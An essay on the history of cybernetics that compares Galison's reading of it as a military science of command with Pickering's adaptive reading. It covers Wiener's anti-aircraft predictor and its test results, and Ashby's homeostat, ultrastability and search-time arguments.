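# Cybernetics as Command or as Adaptation: Two Histories and Their Bearing on AI Control

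## What is cybernetics, and what do its historians disagree about?

Cybernetics is the study of how systems, from engines to animals to companies, hold to a goal by correcting their own behaviour. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, took the name from the Greek word for steersman and applied it to the theory of control and communication in machines and animals. The field flourished between the late 1940s and the 1960s among engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists, anthropologists and managers. Most people who work on its problems today call their field something else.

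The encyclopedia article *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) defines control in cybernetics as maintaining a goal by actively compensating for disturbances. This definition doesn't specify who sets the goal or how well the controller has to understand what it controls. Historians describe the field very differently on those two points.

### Feedback, regulators and black boxes

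One of Wiener's examples was the household thermostat, which is set to the temperature the household wants. When the room is colder than that, the thermostat opens a damper or sends more fuel to the furnace, and when the room is warmer, it cuts the supply. The heating changes the temperature, which then determines what the heating does next. Feedback is this use of a system's results to correct its next action. The thermostat's feedback is negative because it opposes any departure from the setting. The thermostat is also a regulator, the part of a system that acts to keep some quantity within limits despite disturbances.

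Engineers valued feedback because it can keep a machine's output close to a target even when nobody has measured the conditions that affect it, such as a room's insulation, the weather or the number of open windows. Suppose people want a room 20 degrees warmer than the street, and a heater supplies 9 degrees of warmth for every degree the room falls short. The room settles at 18 degrees above the street, leaving a gap of 2. If better insulation then doubles the heater's effect, the room settles just under 19 degrees above the street, because the heater eases off as the gap shrinks. Without feedback, the rise would double to 36 degrees. In Wiener's general formula, the output is A/(1 + λA) times the input, where A is the strength of the machine and λ is the share of its output that returns for comparison. The larger A is, the less the output depends on A.

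If a thermostat's correction is strong and arrives late, it pushes the room's temperature past the setting, and the next correction pushes it past again in the other direction. Wiener compared a badly designed thermostat to a patient with an injury to the cerebellum, who cannot pick up a glass of water without spilling it.

A black box is a system known only by what goes in and what comes out. A thermostat is a black box to somebody who learns what it does by turning the dial and watching the thermometer, without opening the case. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, traces the term to wartime work on radar. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out a theory of black boxes for cases where part of a system cannot be observed directly. A gunner treats an enemy pilot as a black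 box because he cannot question him, while a doctor may treat a brain as one because it is too complicated to understand as a whole. The two histories of cybernetics start from roughly these two situations.

### The people and the dates

Histories of cybernetics usually begin with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short article that tried to make purpose a respectable scientific concept. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had already spent part of the war trying to predict the flight of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and they wrote the article with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The three ignored an object's inner structure and looked only at its output and how that related to its input. They sorted behaviour by a series of divisions. Active behaviour, in which the object supplies its own energy, may be random or purposeful. Purposeful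 behaviour is directed at a final condition, such as contact with a target. By this definition a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock, however orderly, does not. Some purposeful behaviour is not corrected along the way, as when a snake strikes at a frog. Some involves continuous feedback, and some of that also involves prediction, as when a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

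Thermostats and steam-engine governors were already old in 1943. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a short introduction to that year's article, Andrew Pickering identifies the article's generality as the founding move, since it applied one analysis of purpose to machines, animals and deliberate human action. That generality also drew the first serious objection. In 1950, as Galison recounts in the interview, the philosopher Richard Taylor complained that the definition excluded nothing, so a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful. Wiener and a colleague accepted that a loaded roulette wheel has a purpose, and answered only that it is passive while a guided missile is active. "Purpose" in cybernetics means a pattern that an outside observer can detect, whether or not anyone inside the system wants anything.

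In the United States, the Macy conferences, hosted by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, turned this programme into a movement. Their published transactions are dated 1946 to 1953, though Heylighen and Joslyn count the conferences from 1944. The participants included Wiener; the brain scientist Warren McCulloch, who modelled nerve cells as logical switches; the mathematician John von Neumann; and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Wiener's book appeared in 1948, midway through the series.

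Britain had its own circle, the Ratio Club. John Bates, a neurologist at a London hospital, founded it in 1949 as a dining club for people who, in his phrase, "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". It had twenty-one members and a rule against professors, and it met regularly until 1955, with a reunion in 1958. According to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*, it focused mainly on the brain sciences, whereas the American group leaned towards mathematics and later spread into the social sciences. One member was Ashby, then director of research at a mental hospital in Gloucester, who built the homeostat, a machine that altered its own connections. Another was W. Grey Walter, a specialist in the electrical activity of the brain, who built small wandering robots that he called tortoises. McCulloch, from the American group, attended when he was in the country.

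Two younger men took the British work beyond the laboratory. Stafford Beer read Wiener's book in 1950 while working for a steel company, and spent the rest of his life applying cybernetics to management and government. Gordon Pask built teaching machines and worked in theatre and architecture. Historians often count Bateson among the British cyberneticians even though he took part in the Macy conferences, so cybernetics cannot be strictly divided into American and British branches.

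The field then declined, which Heylighen and Joslyn attribute mostly to the rapid growth of computer science, artificial intelligence and control engineering. These disciplines had grown out of cybernetics, and they drew away enthusiasm, money and people. Many of those who stayed turned in the early 1970s to "second-order cybernetics", which studies the observer of a system along with the system. Galison remarks that cybernetics faded fairly quickly in America, while the Soviet Union first rejected it and then made it almost a state philosophy. Pickering gave a similar account of the decline in an interview, Cosmonaut's *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain* (2021). In his account, a series of meetings had held together Wiener's mixture of brain science, feedback engineering, information theory and computing, and afterwards each part went back to its own discipline.

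### Two histories

On the command reading, cybernetics is a science of domination. The main text for this reading is Galison's 1994 article *The Ontology of the Enemy*. In Galison's account, Wiener's anti-aircraft work led him to see the enemy pilot as a self-correcting mechanism, and he extended that picture first to the Allied gunner and then to human beings in general. Anyone who borrows cybernetics therefore borrows something of a military way of organising things, along with its idea of an opponent. Critics outside the history of science have been harsher, treating the field as a science of policing. Galison is more careful. In a later interview with the same title as the article, he rejects both the view that people can separate an idea completely from its context and the view that an idea carries its whole context forever. He observes that Nazi researchers developed life jackets in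 concentration camps, and that nobody who puts on a life jacket endorses the camps. He urges caution about how much comes with a borrowed concept, which is a weaker claim than the one people often attribute to him.

Pickering (2010) set out the adaptive reading in *The Cybernetic Brain*, countering the image of cybernetics as, in his publisher's words, a "grim military or industrial science of control". He studied Walter, Ashby, Bateson, Beer, Pask and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, and argued that they shared an ontology, an account of what the world is made of and how it behaves. In that account, the world can always surprise us and nobody will ever fully master it. People act by trying something, seeing how the world responds and adjusting, and Pickering calls this exchange between people and things a "dance of agency". The best support in print comes from Beer, who set apart a class of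 "exceedingly complex" systems, such as the brain, the economy and the company, and assigned them to cybernetics because nobody could expect to describe them completely.

Looking back in a conference talk, *Pickering's Cybernetics*, Pickering (2025) admits that he "made up" his own story of what the cyberneticians had in common, that it covers only part of their work, and that none of them states it explicitly. He still thinks it reaches a deeper level than the writings he took it from. He may be right, but the adaptive reading is still an interpretation of what these men built and did, and a reader cannot confirm it by looking up a passage.

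The two histories also focus on different people. Galison's central figure is Wiener. Pickering says he got no joy from reading Wiener and found McCulloch baffling, and he wrote about other people. To some extent, both could be right about their own group and still disagree about which group represents the field. A review of Pickering's book in boundary 2 online holds that the British tradition had relatively little influence within cybernetics. This seems too strong. Heylighen and Joslyn count Ashby among the founding fathers and give one of his results, the law of requisite variety, its own section. In the diary of his first American journey, quoted in *The Cybernetic Brain*, Beer writes that Wiener thanked him in 1960 for much of the growing reputation of Wiener's work in Europe. Beer is hardly a neutral witness, but Ashby's standing does not depend on his account.

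### Origin, content and use

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: where cybernetics came from, what its theories say, and what people used it for.

The two sides are closer on origins than their tone suggests, and archives and account books can settle much of the question. Pickering himself traces the 1943 article to the gun predictor, but one article doesn't account for the whole field. Ashby wrote in the preface to his textbook that his aim throughout was to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism, and Bates's rule of admission presupposed that people in Britain had reached similar ideas on their own. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) traces this British strand largely to biologists whom the war had put to work on engineering, so even the independent strand had ties to military work. *The Cybernetic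 Apparatus* (Geoghegan, 2012), a dissertation, adds a civilian patron, the Rockefeller Foundation, and examines how its programmes carried the new communication sciences into linguistics and anthropology.

The history of cybernetics cannot settle what its theories imply. The equation for a feedback loop holds for a torpedo closing on a ship and for a hand reaching for a pencil, and it contains no term for who chose the goal. If a landlord locks the thermostat in a tenant's flat at 16 degrees, the device works exactly as it would if the tenant had chosen the setting, but the tenant is living under somebody else's order. Heylighen and Joslyn draw a related distinction between engineered systems, whose designer decides what they will do, and organisms and societies, which set their own goals. Cyberneticians claimed to cover both. To find out whether their theories favour one of them, a reader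 has to work through the definitions and theorems rather than rely on the inventors' biographies. This applies to Pickering's side too, since a playful robot does not prove that the mathematics behind it implies an unknowable world.

Neither the origin nor the content of these ideas determined how people would use them. After the war Wiener refused to do any more military research, as N. Katherine Hayles recounts in a book chapter that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list. Ashby, by contrast, began from the care of the sick and built machines that adapted, but Pickering does not describe Ashby's view of clinical psychiatry as symmetrical, meaning that doctor and patient adapt to each other. Pickering reserves that description for Bateson, Laing, Beer and Pask.

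## Why do some historians call it a science of command?

Historians who call cybernetics a science of command start with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build a machine to help aim anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Peter Galison argues that Wiener came to see everybody the way he had pictured the enemy pilot. To judge that argument, a reader needs to know what the machine recorded, what it left out and how well it worked.

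### The anti-aircraft predictor

An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, as Najafi and Galison recount, so a gunner who aimed straight at the plane would miss, because the plane would have moved on. He had to forecast its position, and the simplest forecast assumes that the plane will hold its course and speed. If it has covered 1,000 yards in the last ten seconds, it should cover another 2,000 in the next twenty. If x(n) is the plane's position at second n, the forecast is x(n) + 2[x(n) − x(n−10)], or 3x(n) − 2x(n−10). Multiplying x(n) by 3 turns a 10-yard error in reading the present position into a 30-yard error in the forecast. The forecast is also off because no pilot flies perfectly straight, even when he tries.

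Wiener began work on the problem in late 1940, under a contract with the fire-control section of the National Defense Research Committee, which organised American military research. His first design was an electrical network that followed smooth curves well but swung far past the plane whenever the plane changed course. His final report to the committee, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942), explains that the better the network extrapolated a straight run, the more violently it overreacted to a turn. He and Bigelow therefore turned to statistics.

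They recorded the plane's position once a second and measured how closely its movement in one second resembled its movement one second later, two seconds later and so on. For each interval, they multiplied the paired movements together and averaged the products to get an autocorrelation coefficient. A plane that weaves slowly has high coefficients at short intervals, because if it is drifting left now, it will probably still be drifting left two seconds later. Wiener used the coefficients to calculate eleven weights, one for the plane's present position and one for its position at each of the previous ten seconds. He multiplied each position by its weight and added the results to forecast the plane's position 20 seconds ahead. He chose the weights that minimized the average squared distance between the forecast and actual positions.

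This calculation did not depend on why a plane moved as it did. If a plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the result was the same whether the cause was a design fault, a clumsy pilot or the wind. Wiener treated the gunner's reaction time and the time his gun took to turn in the same way as the plane's behaviour. Engineers call a device that corrects its own motion by feedback a servomechanism, and Wiener regarded both the pilot and the gunner as servomechanisms in a single system.

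Galison says that the machine started each time with an empty record and learned the habits of one pilot. In the tests in his final report, however, Wiener calculated the formula's weights from one recorded flight and then tried them on another, because a useful method had to work on flights it was not designed on. He could find weights that slightly improved the score on either flight, but none that improved it on both. This fits Galison's remark that one pilot's data predicted another pilot badly. But testing this way also means that the machine was a fixed formula, which did not learn a pilot's habits during the flight.

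### How well the predictor worked

Bigelow first tested the method in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator chased it with a second spot, using a control that Bigelow had made misleading so that nobody could follow the light accurately. The network then predicted the operator's erratic movements. In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow showed their predictor to the committee's scientists. George Stibitz, a mathematician from Bell Telephone Laboratories who operated it, recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". This account comes from *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a dissertation on the engineering of feedback between 1916 and 1945. Warren Weaver, who ran the fire-control section, wondered whether he had seen a useful miracle or a useless one.

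Wiener's method did less well on real aircraft. He tested it on two flights, numbered 303 and 304, that the army had recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina, and counted a hit whenever a forecast fell within 40 yards of the plane. In December 1942 he reported how it compared with a simple rule that extended the last ten seconds of flight in a straight line. His method scored 43 hits to the rule's 41 on flight 303, which he had used to set the method's weights, but 48 to the rule's 53 on flight 304.

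In January 1943 Wiener reported a second comparison, built around the method of Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs. Bode's original method drew a straight line from a fixed point early in the flight. A modified version drew it from the plane's position ten seconds earlier. Wiener's version was Bode's method with a statistical correction for sideways errors. Each trial covered about 165 seconds of flight.

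| Method | Hits, flight 303 | Hits, flight 304 | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode, fixed starting point | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Bode, starting point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| Bode with Wiener's correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

Wiener's statistics did no better than moving the starting point, which took far less machinery. Two flights are weak evidence, and Wiener said a fair test would need dozens or hundreds. He also measured success by squared error, which put his method at a disadvantage. Squaring the errors favors methods that avoid very large misses, but a gunner gains nothing when a shell bursts a hundred yards from the plane instead of a mile. Wiener knew this but had found no better measure that he could handle mathematically. He expected his method to show an advantage only at much shorter times of flight, and Galison puts its practical limit at a couple of seconds. Wiener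 told the committee that long-range prediction had reached the point of diminishing returns, and the committee ended his project that month.

### Galison's argument

Galison distinguishes three ways in which the Allies pictured their enemies. One was a racial caricature. Another was the anonymous population of a city far below a bomber. The third was a cold, rational opponent whose moves a machine could model, and this was Wiener's enemy. Galison's argument from that picture has four premises and a conclusion:

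1. A gunner cannot question an enemy pilot. He can only observe the plane, so he treats the pilot and the plane together as a black box.
2. Over a few seconds the predictor imitated human movements so well that Wiener came to see intention as nothing more than self-correcting motion towards a goal.
3. The gunner is part of the same system, and the same analysis fits him.
4. Nothing in the analysis restricts it to war. Wiener extended it to the heart, to the sense of where one's limbs are, to human intentions in general and in the end to nature.
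5. Therefore the cybernetic picture of a human being is an enlarged picture of an enemy, and people who adopt it take on some of its associations with combat.

Galison first argued this in a 1994 article, and the annotation site Hypothes.is (2022) reproduces long passages of it. He describes the meanings of cybernetic devices as "indissolubly tied to their genealogy", but also warns readers not to treat cybernetics as "a logically impelled set of beliefs". The two statements are compatible if the tie is cultural. Galison claims that people who met these ideas in wartime, or inherited them from people who had, understood them through the war, not that the equations imply anything about enemies.

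The predictor's poor results do little to weaken Galison's argument, which requires only that the machine impressed Wiener. The demonstration of July 1942 makes that easy to believe. Galison even suggests that Wiener extended his ideas beyond gunnery because the predictor worked poorly as a weapon.

Command is harder to see here, because an enemy pilot takes no orders from the gunner trying to shoot him down. If command means that one party sets the goal and expects another to comply, it describes the gunner's position much better than the pilot's. Galison's best evidence of command comes from Wiener's later writing, where he distinguished messages that explore the universe from messages that control it, and compared them to the indicative and imperative moods in grammar. Galison takes Wiener to have regarded power and control as central to cybernetics as a whole.

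Other historians have applied the military reading beyond Wiener. Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World*, connects Cold War computing and the psychology that developed around it with the American military's hope of central command over a global conflict. Philip Mirowski, in *Machine Dreams*, argues that post-war economics took much of its picture of the rational agent from sciences the military had developed and funded.

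### Defining purpose from the outside

The 1943 article by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow moves from pilots to people in general. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. The phrase "may be interpreted" means that the observer judges whether behaviour is purposeful.

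Richard Taylor's examples included a clock that breaks down on New Year's Eve and a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by. The brick reaches a definite relation to another object, but nobody thinks it had a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) answered him in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* by distinguishing passive from active objects. This distinction separates the brick from a guided missile, but it doesn't help with the clock, which runs on its own spring.

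Feedback offers a better answer, which is to disturb the object and see whether it corrects for the disturbance. If a wave pushes a homing torpedo aside, the torpedo turns back towards the ship. If somebody stops the clock for an hour in November, it has no mechanism for making up the hour so that it still breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. With this test, the definition rules out both the clock and the brick. It still counts a thermostat as purposeful, but Wiener was happy with that.

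Taylor also complains that the definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by purpose, and this bears more directly on Galison's argument. An observer who can only watch a pilot has to infer his purpose from his movements, so Wiener's account of the pilot left out only what nobody could find out. But a driver who means to turn left at the next junction knows it before the car turns, and a passenger can ask her. The gunner is like the driver. Wiener could have asked him what he was trying to do, as Galison points out, but left the answer out of the analysis anyway.

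How far Wiener meant to take this is debatable. In the reply to Taylor, he and Rosenblueth maintained that humans do not differ from machines "as objects of scientific enquiry" and called the question of whether machines can be like men irrelevant to science. On a narrow reading, they were only recommending that scientists study both by the same methods. Galison reads the reply as a claim about what people are, and an exchange from November 1944 gives him some support, because it suggests that Wiener was interested in more than method. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked Wiener whether circuits could reproduce mental abilities besides intention. Wiener agreed to reduce them one by one, and Boring gave him a list of fourteen.

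### The two devils

Wiener later described science as a contest. In a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, the scientist plays a game against "the arch-enemy, disorganization", and Wiener asks whether this enemy is a Manichaean or an Augustinian devil. The Manichaeans believed in an active power of evil, so a Manichaean devil is a cunning opponent who bluffs and changes his methods to win. St Augustine thought of evil as something missing, so an Augustinian devil has no will of its own and never changes the rules. Nature is an Augustinian devil, since the laws of physics may be hard to find but don't change to avoid discovery.

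Galison uses the distinction to show how much the war shaped Wiener's thinking, since Wiener came to see even the study of nature as a struggle with an adversary. Galison classes the enemy pilot as a Manichean opponent, along with the players in John von Neumann's game theory, whom Wiener described as perfectly intelligent and perfectly ruthless.

But the predictor could not cope with a Manichean opponent. Statistical forecasts work only if the future resembles the past in the relevant respects, as Wiener said in his report. The flights he used were roughly straight and level, over an American base. In his letter of January 1943, he wrote that a pilot who dodged at 10,000 feet or more would curve too sharply during the shell's flight for any forecast to be worth making. The mathematics treated the pilot as an Augustinian devil, a source of irregularities with stable statistics, so a cunning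 pilot could defeat the predictor by changing his habits. Galison is right that Wiener spoke of the enemy as an intelligent adversary, but the equations he carried over into cybernetics could not represent one.

### The engineers who got there first

Mindell's history of fire control changes the order of events in Galison's story. In May 1941 the engineer Harold Hazen visited the army's anti-aircraft research sites and urged Weaver to learn as much as possible about "the human being as a servo". He was thinking of the men who turned handwheels to keep a sight on the target. Psychologists at several universities took up the subject. A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Labs described the whole loop, in which the operator's eye and brain detect the gap between the cross-hairs and the plane, his muscles amplify the signal, and the handwheel moves the sight to shrink the gap. Wiener first wrote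 about the operator as part of a feedback system in the spring of 1942, when the idea was already common among the people around him.

These engineers reached the idea of a human servomechanism by starting with men on their own side, whom they could question and test, rather than with an enemy pilot. In one study, researchers used psychiatric interviews, ink blots and electric shocks to try to work out which of five British sailors had broken down in combat off Crete, but failed. Galison traces the idea from the enemy to the gunner and then to humanity, which may describe how Wiener's thinking developed. The wider group of fire-control engineers, however, started with the gunner, so their version of the idea was military but not based on an enemy.

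Mindell's evidence also includes a clearer case of command than anything in the predictor. In 1945 Ivan Getting, a physicist at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was trying to persuade the US Navy to adopt a fully automatic gun system. He argued that human judgement introduced wrong guesses, and that operators succumbed to battle fever and thought too slowly. In such a system, the designers set the goal and treat the operator's judgement as a defect. Getting did not need cybernetics to make this argument, which came three years before Wiener's book.

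The automatic guns that succeeded did not depend on a model of the enemy pilot's mind, which makes the pilot look less important still. In the summer of 1944 Germany launched thousands of V-1 flying bombs at London. The defenders aimed their guns with an automatic radar and a Bell Labs computer called the M-9, and fired shells with a new fuse that set them off near the target. Between 17 July and 31 August these guns shot down 1,286 V-1s, about a third of those that Germany sent in that period. The M-9's calculations relied on the target staying at a constant height. Enemy bomber crews had quickly learned to vary their height, but the V-1 had no crew. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, neither the Bell system nor Wiener's was accurate enough to bring down aircraft reliably until the new fuse arrived.

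Feedback engineering also had civilian roots. Mindell follows four lines of work that led into wartime fire control: naval gunnery, the Sperry company's work, telephone amplifiers at Bell Labs, and MIT's research on electric power networks. Cybernetics also drew on physiology. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the field, leads up to the 1943 article with the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis, the body's ability to keep conditions such as temperature steady. Rosenblueth had been Cannon's chief collaborator.

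Mindell also summarises an argument by the historian Otto Mayr, who saw the clock as the model machine of authoritarian order because its instructions pass from the centre outwards and nothing comes back. Mayr linked self-regulating devices with eighteenth-century British liberalism, and with Adam Smith's account of how supply and demand balance without anyone directing them. If a device keeps the associations of its origins, feedback had liberal associations more than a century and a half before Wiener's predictor. A historian who relies on genealogy has to explain why the wartime associations should matter more. Galison's answer is that the war gave thousands of engineers direct experience of feedback and black boxes, with some $2 billion going into radar alone. This is a good reason to expect military associations in America after 1945, but it doesn't show that they displaced all others.

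Yet Mindell thinks the connection between cybernetics and the military was broader than Galison's story about one pilot suggests, and that Wiener helped to hide it. He observes that Wiener named Leibniz, Pascal, Maxwell and Gibbs as the ancestors of cybernetics and almost never cited the engineers who had worked on feedback before him. Mindell thinks this made ideas that engineers had developed largely for weapons look civilian and philosophical.

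### Wiener's refusal and Bateson's use

Hiroshima turned Wiener against military work. In the early 1940s, according to Mindell, he had suggested filling anti-aircraft shells with flammable gas and proposed ways of setting fire to forests and grain crops. After the bombing, in a letter that Galison quotes, he described "an acute attack of conscience" and considered giving up science, because he knew no way to publish his work without letting it fall into the wrong hands. He refused a guided-missile researcher's request for a copy of his wartime paper on prediction, and explained his position in a January 1947 magazine article, "A Scientist Rebels".

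Wiener's refusal to do military work was less complete than the chapter Schultz posted suggests. Mindell found that Wiener consulted occasionally for the military into the early 1950s, and that his attitude softened with time.

This episode does not prove that cybernetics was never really a military science, although Wiener's defenders may cite it as proof. Galison points out that Wiener's fears strengthened the connection in his own mind between cybernetics and weapons. The letter does show that Wiener thought his results could be applied outside the work that produced them. He worried because anybody could use them for purposes he had not chosen and could not prevent, but their wide applicability also made peaceful uses possible.

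Galison accepts that much, saying in the interview with Najafi that Gregory Bateson "is not trying to kill people with torpedoes". Bateson used feedback to study societies and to restate his theory of the double bind, in which a person faces contradictory demands and cannot escape them. Galison's warning about what comes with a borrowed concept is fair to writers who adopt the black-box picture of human beings without noticing that gunners used it on people they could not talk to. To apply the warning to Bateson, a historian would have to find something in his work on families or societies that only the gunnery explains, and Galison offers no example in the interview.

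## How did Ashby's homeostat adapt?

The homeostat that Ashby demonstrated in 1948 could change its own settings when they stopped working, unlike Wiener's predictor, which had fixed weights. It had no practical use. It only brought four magnets back to the middle of their range after somebody disturbed them, even if that person had also altered its wiring.

Ashby first wrote about the homeostat in his notebooks on 19 November 1946 (British Library, 2016), and he built it from military surplus parts. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared it to four storage batteries set in a square and reported Ashby's view that nobody had yet designed anything closer to a synthetic human brain. He told the magazine that calculating machines only took orders, but that his machine "really thinks", at least in the sense that it acted on its own. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) gave a more sober account,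 with wiring diagrams and recordings of the machine at work.

### Four magnets and four switches

The homeostat consisted of four identical units. Each had a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. The magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet swung, the voltage at the wire changed, and a valve converted that voltage into a current. The current increased with the magnet's distance from the centre, and its direction depended on which side the magnet was on.

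Each unit sent its current to the other three. The incoming currents passed through coils beside each unit's magnet and pushed it one way or the other, so every magnet's movement affected all the rest and, through them, itself. A potentiometer determined how much of each incoming current reached the coil, and a commutator determined its direction. Depending on these settings, the currents either opposed any disturbance, so that the magnets returned to the centre, or reinforced it, so that they swung further and further out.

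An operator could choose these settings by hand, but Ashby also gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which put different values into the circuit. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back inside the limit. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, though Ashby notes that they were not all different.

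*Sketches of Another Future* (Pickering, 2010) describes the homeostat as reconfiguring itself at random. This is true in that Ashby took the switch values from a published table of random numbers, so he had not designed any position to deal with a particular disturbance. But the switches stepped through their positions in a fixed order, so anybody who knew the angles of the four magnets and the positions of the four switches could in principle have predicted what the machine would do next. To somebody who could see only the magnets, its behaviour would sometimes have changed for no apparent reason. Ashby thought this could reconcile people who believed living things were strictly determined with people who believed they were capable of spontaneous change. The first group could be talking about all of a system's variables and the second only about the ones they could observe.

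### From a disturbance to a new stability

One of the recordings in the book shows two units connected to each other. The operator controlled the current from unit 1 to unit 2, and a stepping switch controlled the current from unit 2 back to unit 1. The run went as follows:

1. The operator pushed magnet 2 aside. Magnet 1 swung in the same direction, its current pushed magnet 2 back, and both returned to the centre.
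2. The operator reversed the current from unit 1 to unit 2. Unit 1 now pushed magnet 2 further out instead of back, and both magnets swung past their limits.
3. The switch in unit 1 moved to its next position, which happened to reverse the current from unit 2 to unit 1. The second reversal cancelled the first, and the magnets returned to the centre.
4. The operator pushed magnet 2 aside again as a test. This time magnet 1 swung in the opposite direction, and both magnets came back.

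The operator then reversed the current once more, and the switch had to move three times before the units became stable.

After finishing the machine, Ashby tested it with complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This destabilized a stable group of three units, and the switches stepped until the group was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the group became unstable because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. The test is good evidence that the homeostat could adapt to conditions its designer had not foreseen. It also shows that the settings it found suited its current conditions but were not necessarily better in general.

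### One feedback loop inside another

Ashby called this capacity ultrastability. An ultrastable system changes its own internal connections until its essential variables are back within their limits. These are quantities that must stay within limits for the system to survive, such as an animal's body temperature. In the homeostat, the essential variables were the angles of the magnets.

Di Paolo (2006) describes ultrastability as a double feedback. The inner loop works continuously, like a thermostat. When a magnet moves, its movement produces currents that push it back. The outer loop does nothing while the essential variables stay within their limits. When one of them passes a limit, the outer loop keeps changing the inner loop's settings until the variable returns. In Ashby's 1960 definition, which the Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces, the outer loop is also much slower than the inner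 one. It has to be slower because a new setting takes time to succeed or fail.

Ashby explained the difference with the example of an autopilot that keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on its wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot will respond to a slight roll by making it worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll passed a limit, its connections would change until one brought the plane level and kept it level.

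An ultrastable system also leaves less for its designer to specify. Ashby reckoned that to stabilise an ordinary system of a thousand variables, a designer would have to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly. For an ultrastable system of the same size, he would have to specify only about six things, such as where the limits lie, and the machine would find the rest by trial and error. He could guarantee that the system would end up stable, given enough time, but he would not know which connections would make it so.

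### Was it only a random search?

The homeostat adapted by trying one setting after another until something worked. Ashby argued that trial and error is enough for adaptation if something rejects the failures and keeps the successes. He took the point from the biologist H. S. Jennings, who had studied *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a stream of coloured particles at it, the animal first bent away. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the current of water that carried them to its mouth, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. It kept changing its response until the irritation stopped. Jennings had observed this selection without explaining it, and Ashby offered a mechanism that could produce it.

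This reply works for *Stentor*, but it is less convincing for animals that improve with practice. Ashby also discussed a rat that O. H. Mowrer put in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that turned off the current. At first, the rat jumped, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal, but after about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. The homeostat did not improve gradually like this. Ashby observed that in one run its first three settings failed completely before the fourth completely succeeded, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day.

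The homeostat also lost its old adaptations. If it adapted to one environment, then to a second, and then returned to the first, it had to start again, whereas a child who learns what two times three is doesn't forget two times two. The machine could cope with two alternating environments only by finding one setting that suited both. It did this in one test, but Ashby calculated that the method would soon become hopeless with more environments. Suppose a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine needs a second on average to find one that does. To find a setting that suited twenty environments, it would need 3,200,000,000 centuries. Ashby wrote that for an animal that has to adapt in its own lifetime, "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure".

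### The search-time argument

Ashby used another calculation to explain what was wrong. He imagined a system of 1,000 parts, each with a one in two chance of becoming stable in any given second, and compared three ways the whole system might settle. In the table, N is the number of parts and p is each part's chance of becoming stable per second.

| How the parts settle | Ashby's formula | Time for 1,000 parts |
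|---|---|---|
| All must succeed in the same second | (1/p)ᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| Each starts after the one before it has succeeded | N/p | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| All try at once, and each keeps its success | about 1/p | About 2 seconds |

The book gives about 8 minutes for the second case and about half a second for the third. These figures do not match Ashby's formulas, apparently because he multiplied by one half where he should have divided. The corrected figure for the third case is 2 seconds, but that is only the average wait for a single part. About half of the remaining parts succeed each second, so the last of the thousand would take about 11 seconds. None of this affects his argument, because the first case would take vastly longer than the age of the universe and the other two would take minutes or seconds.

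The parts have the same chance of success in all three cases. The cases differ in whether a part that has succeeded can stay as it is while the others keep searching. Ashby's example was someone watching the last digits of passing number plates, hoping to see 0 to 9 in order. If the digits have to appear on ten consecutive cars, the wait is about ten billion cars, but if other cars can come in between, it is a hundred on average (Ashby said about fifty).

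The homeostat was the first kind of system. All its magnets affected each other, so a setting either stabilised all of them or none. Ashby saw no chance that a much larger version would ever settle, and the human brain has about ten billion nerve cells. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle later used a computer to simulate a robot controlled by a homeostat, and also found that adding units made settling take longer.

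### Loosely joined parts

If the parts of a system are completely separate, each can settle without disturbing the others. Ashby found an example in the sea anemone. An experimenter fed one side of its mouth meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side rejected the paper, but the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately. A system like this improves gradually and keeps what it has learned.

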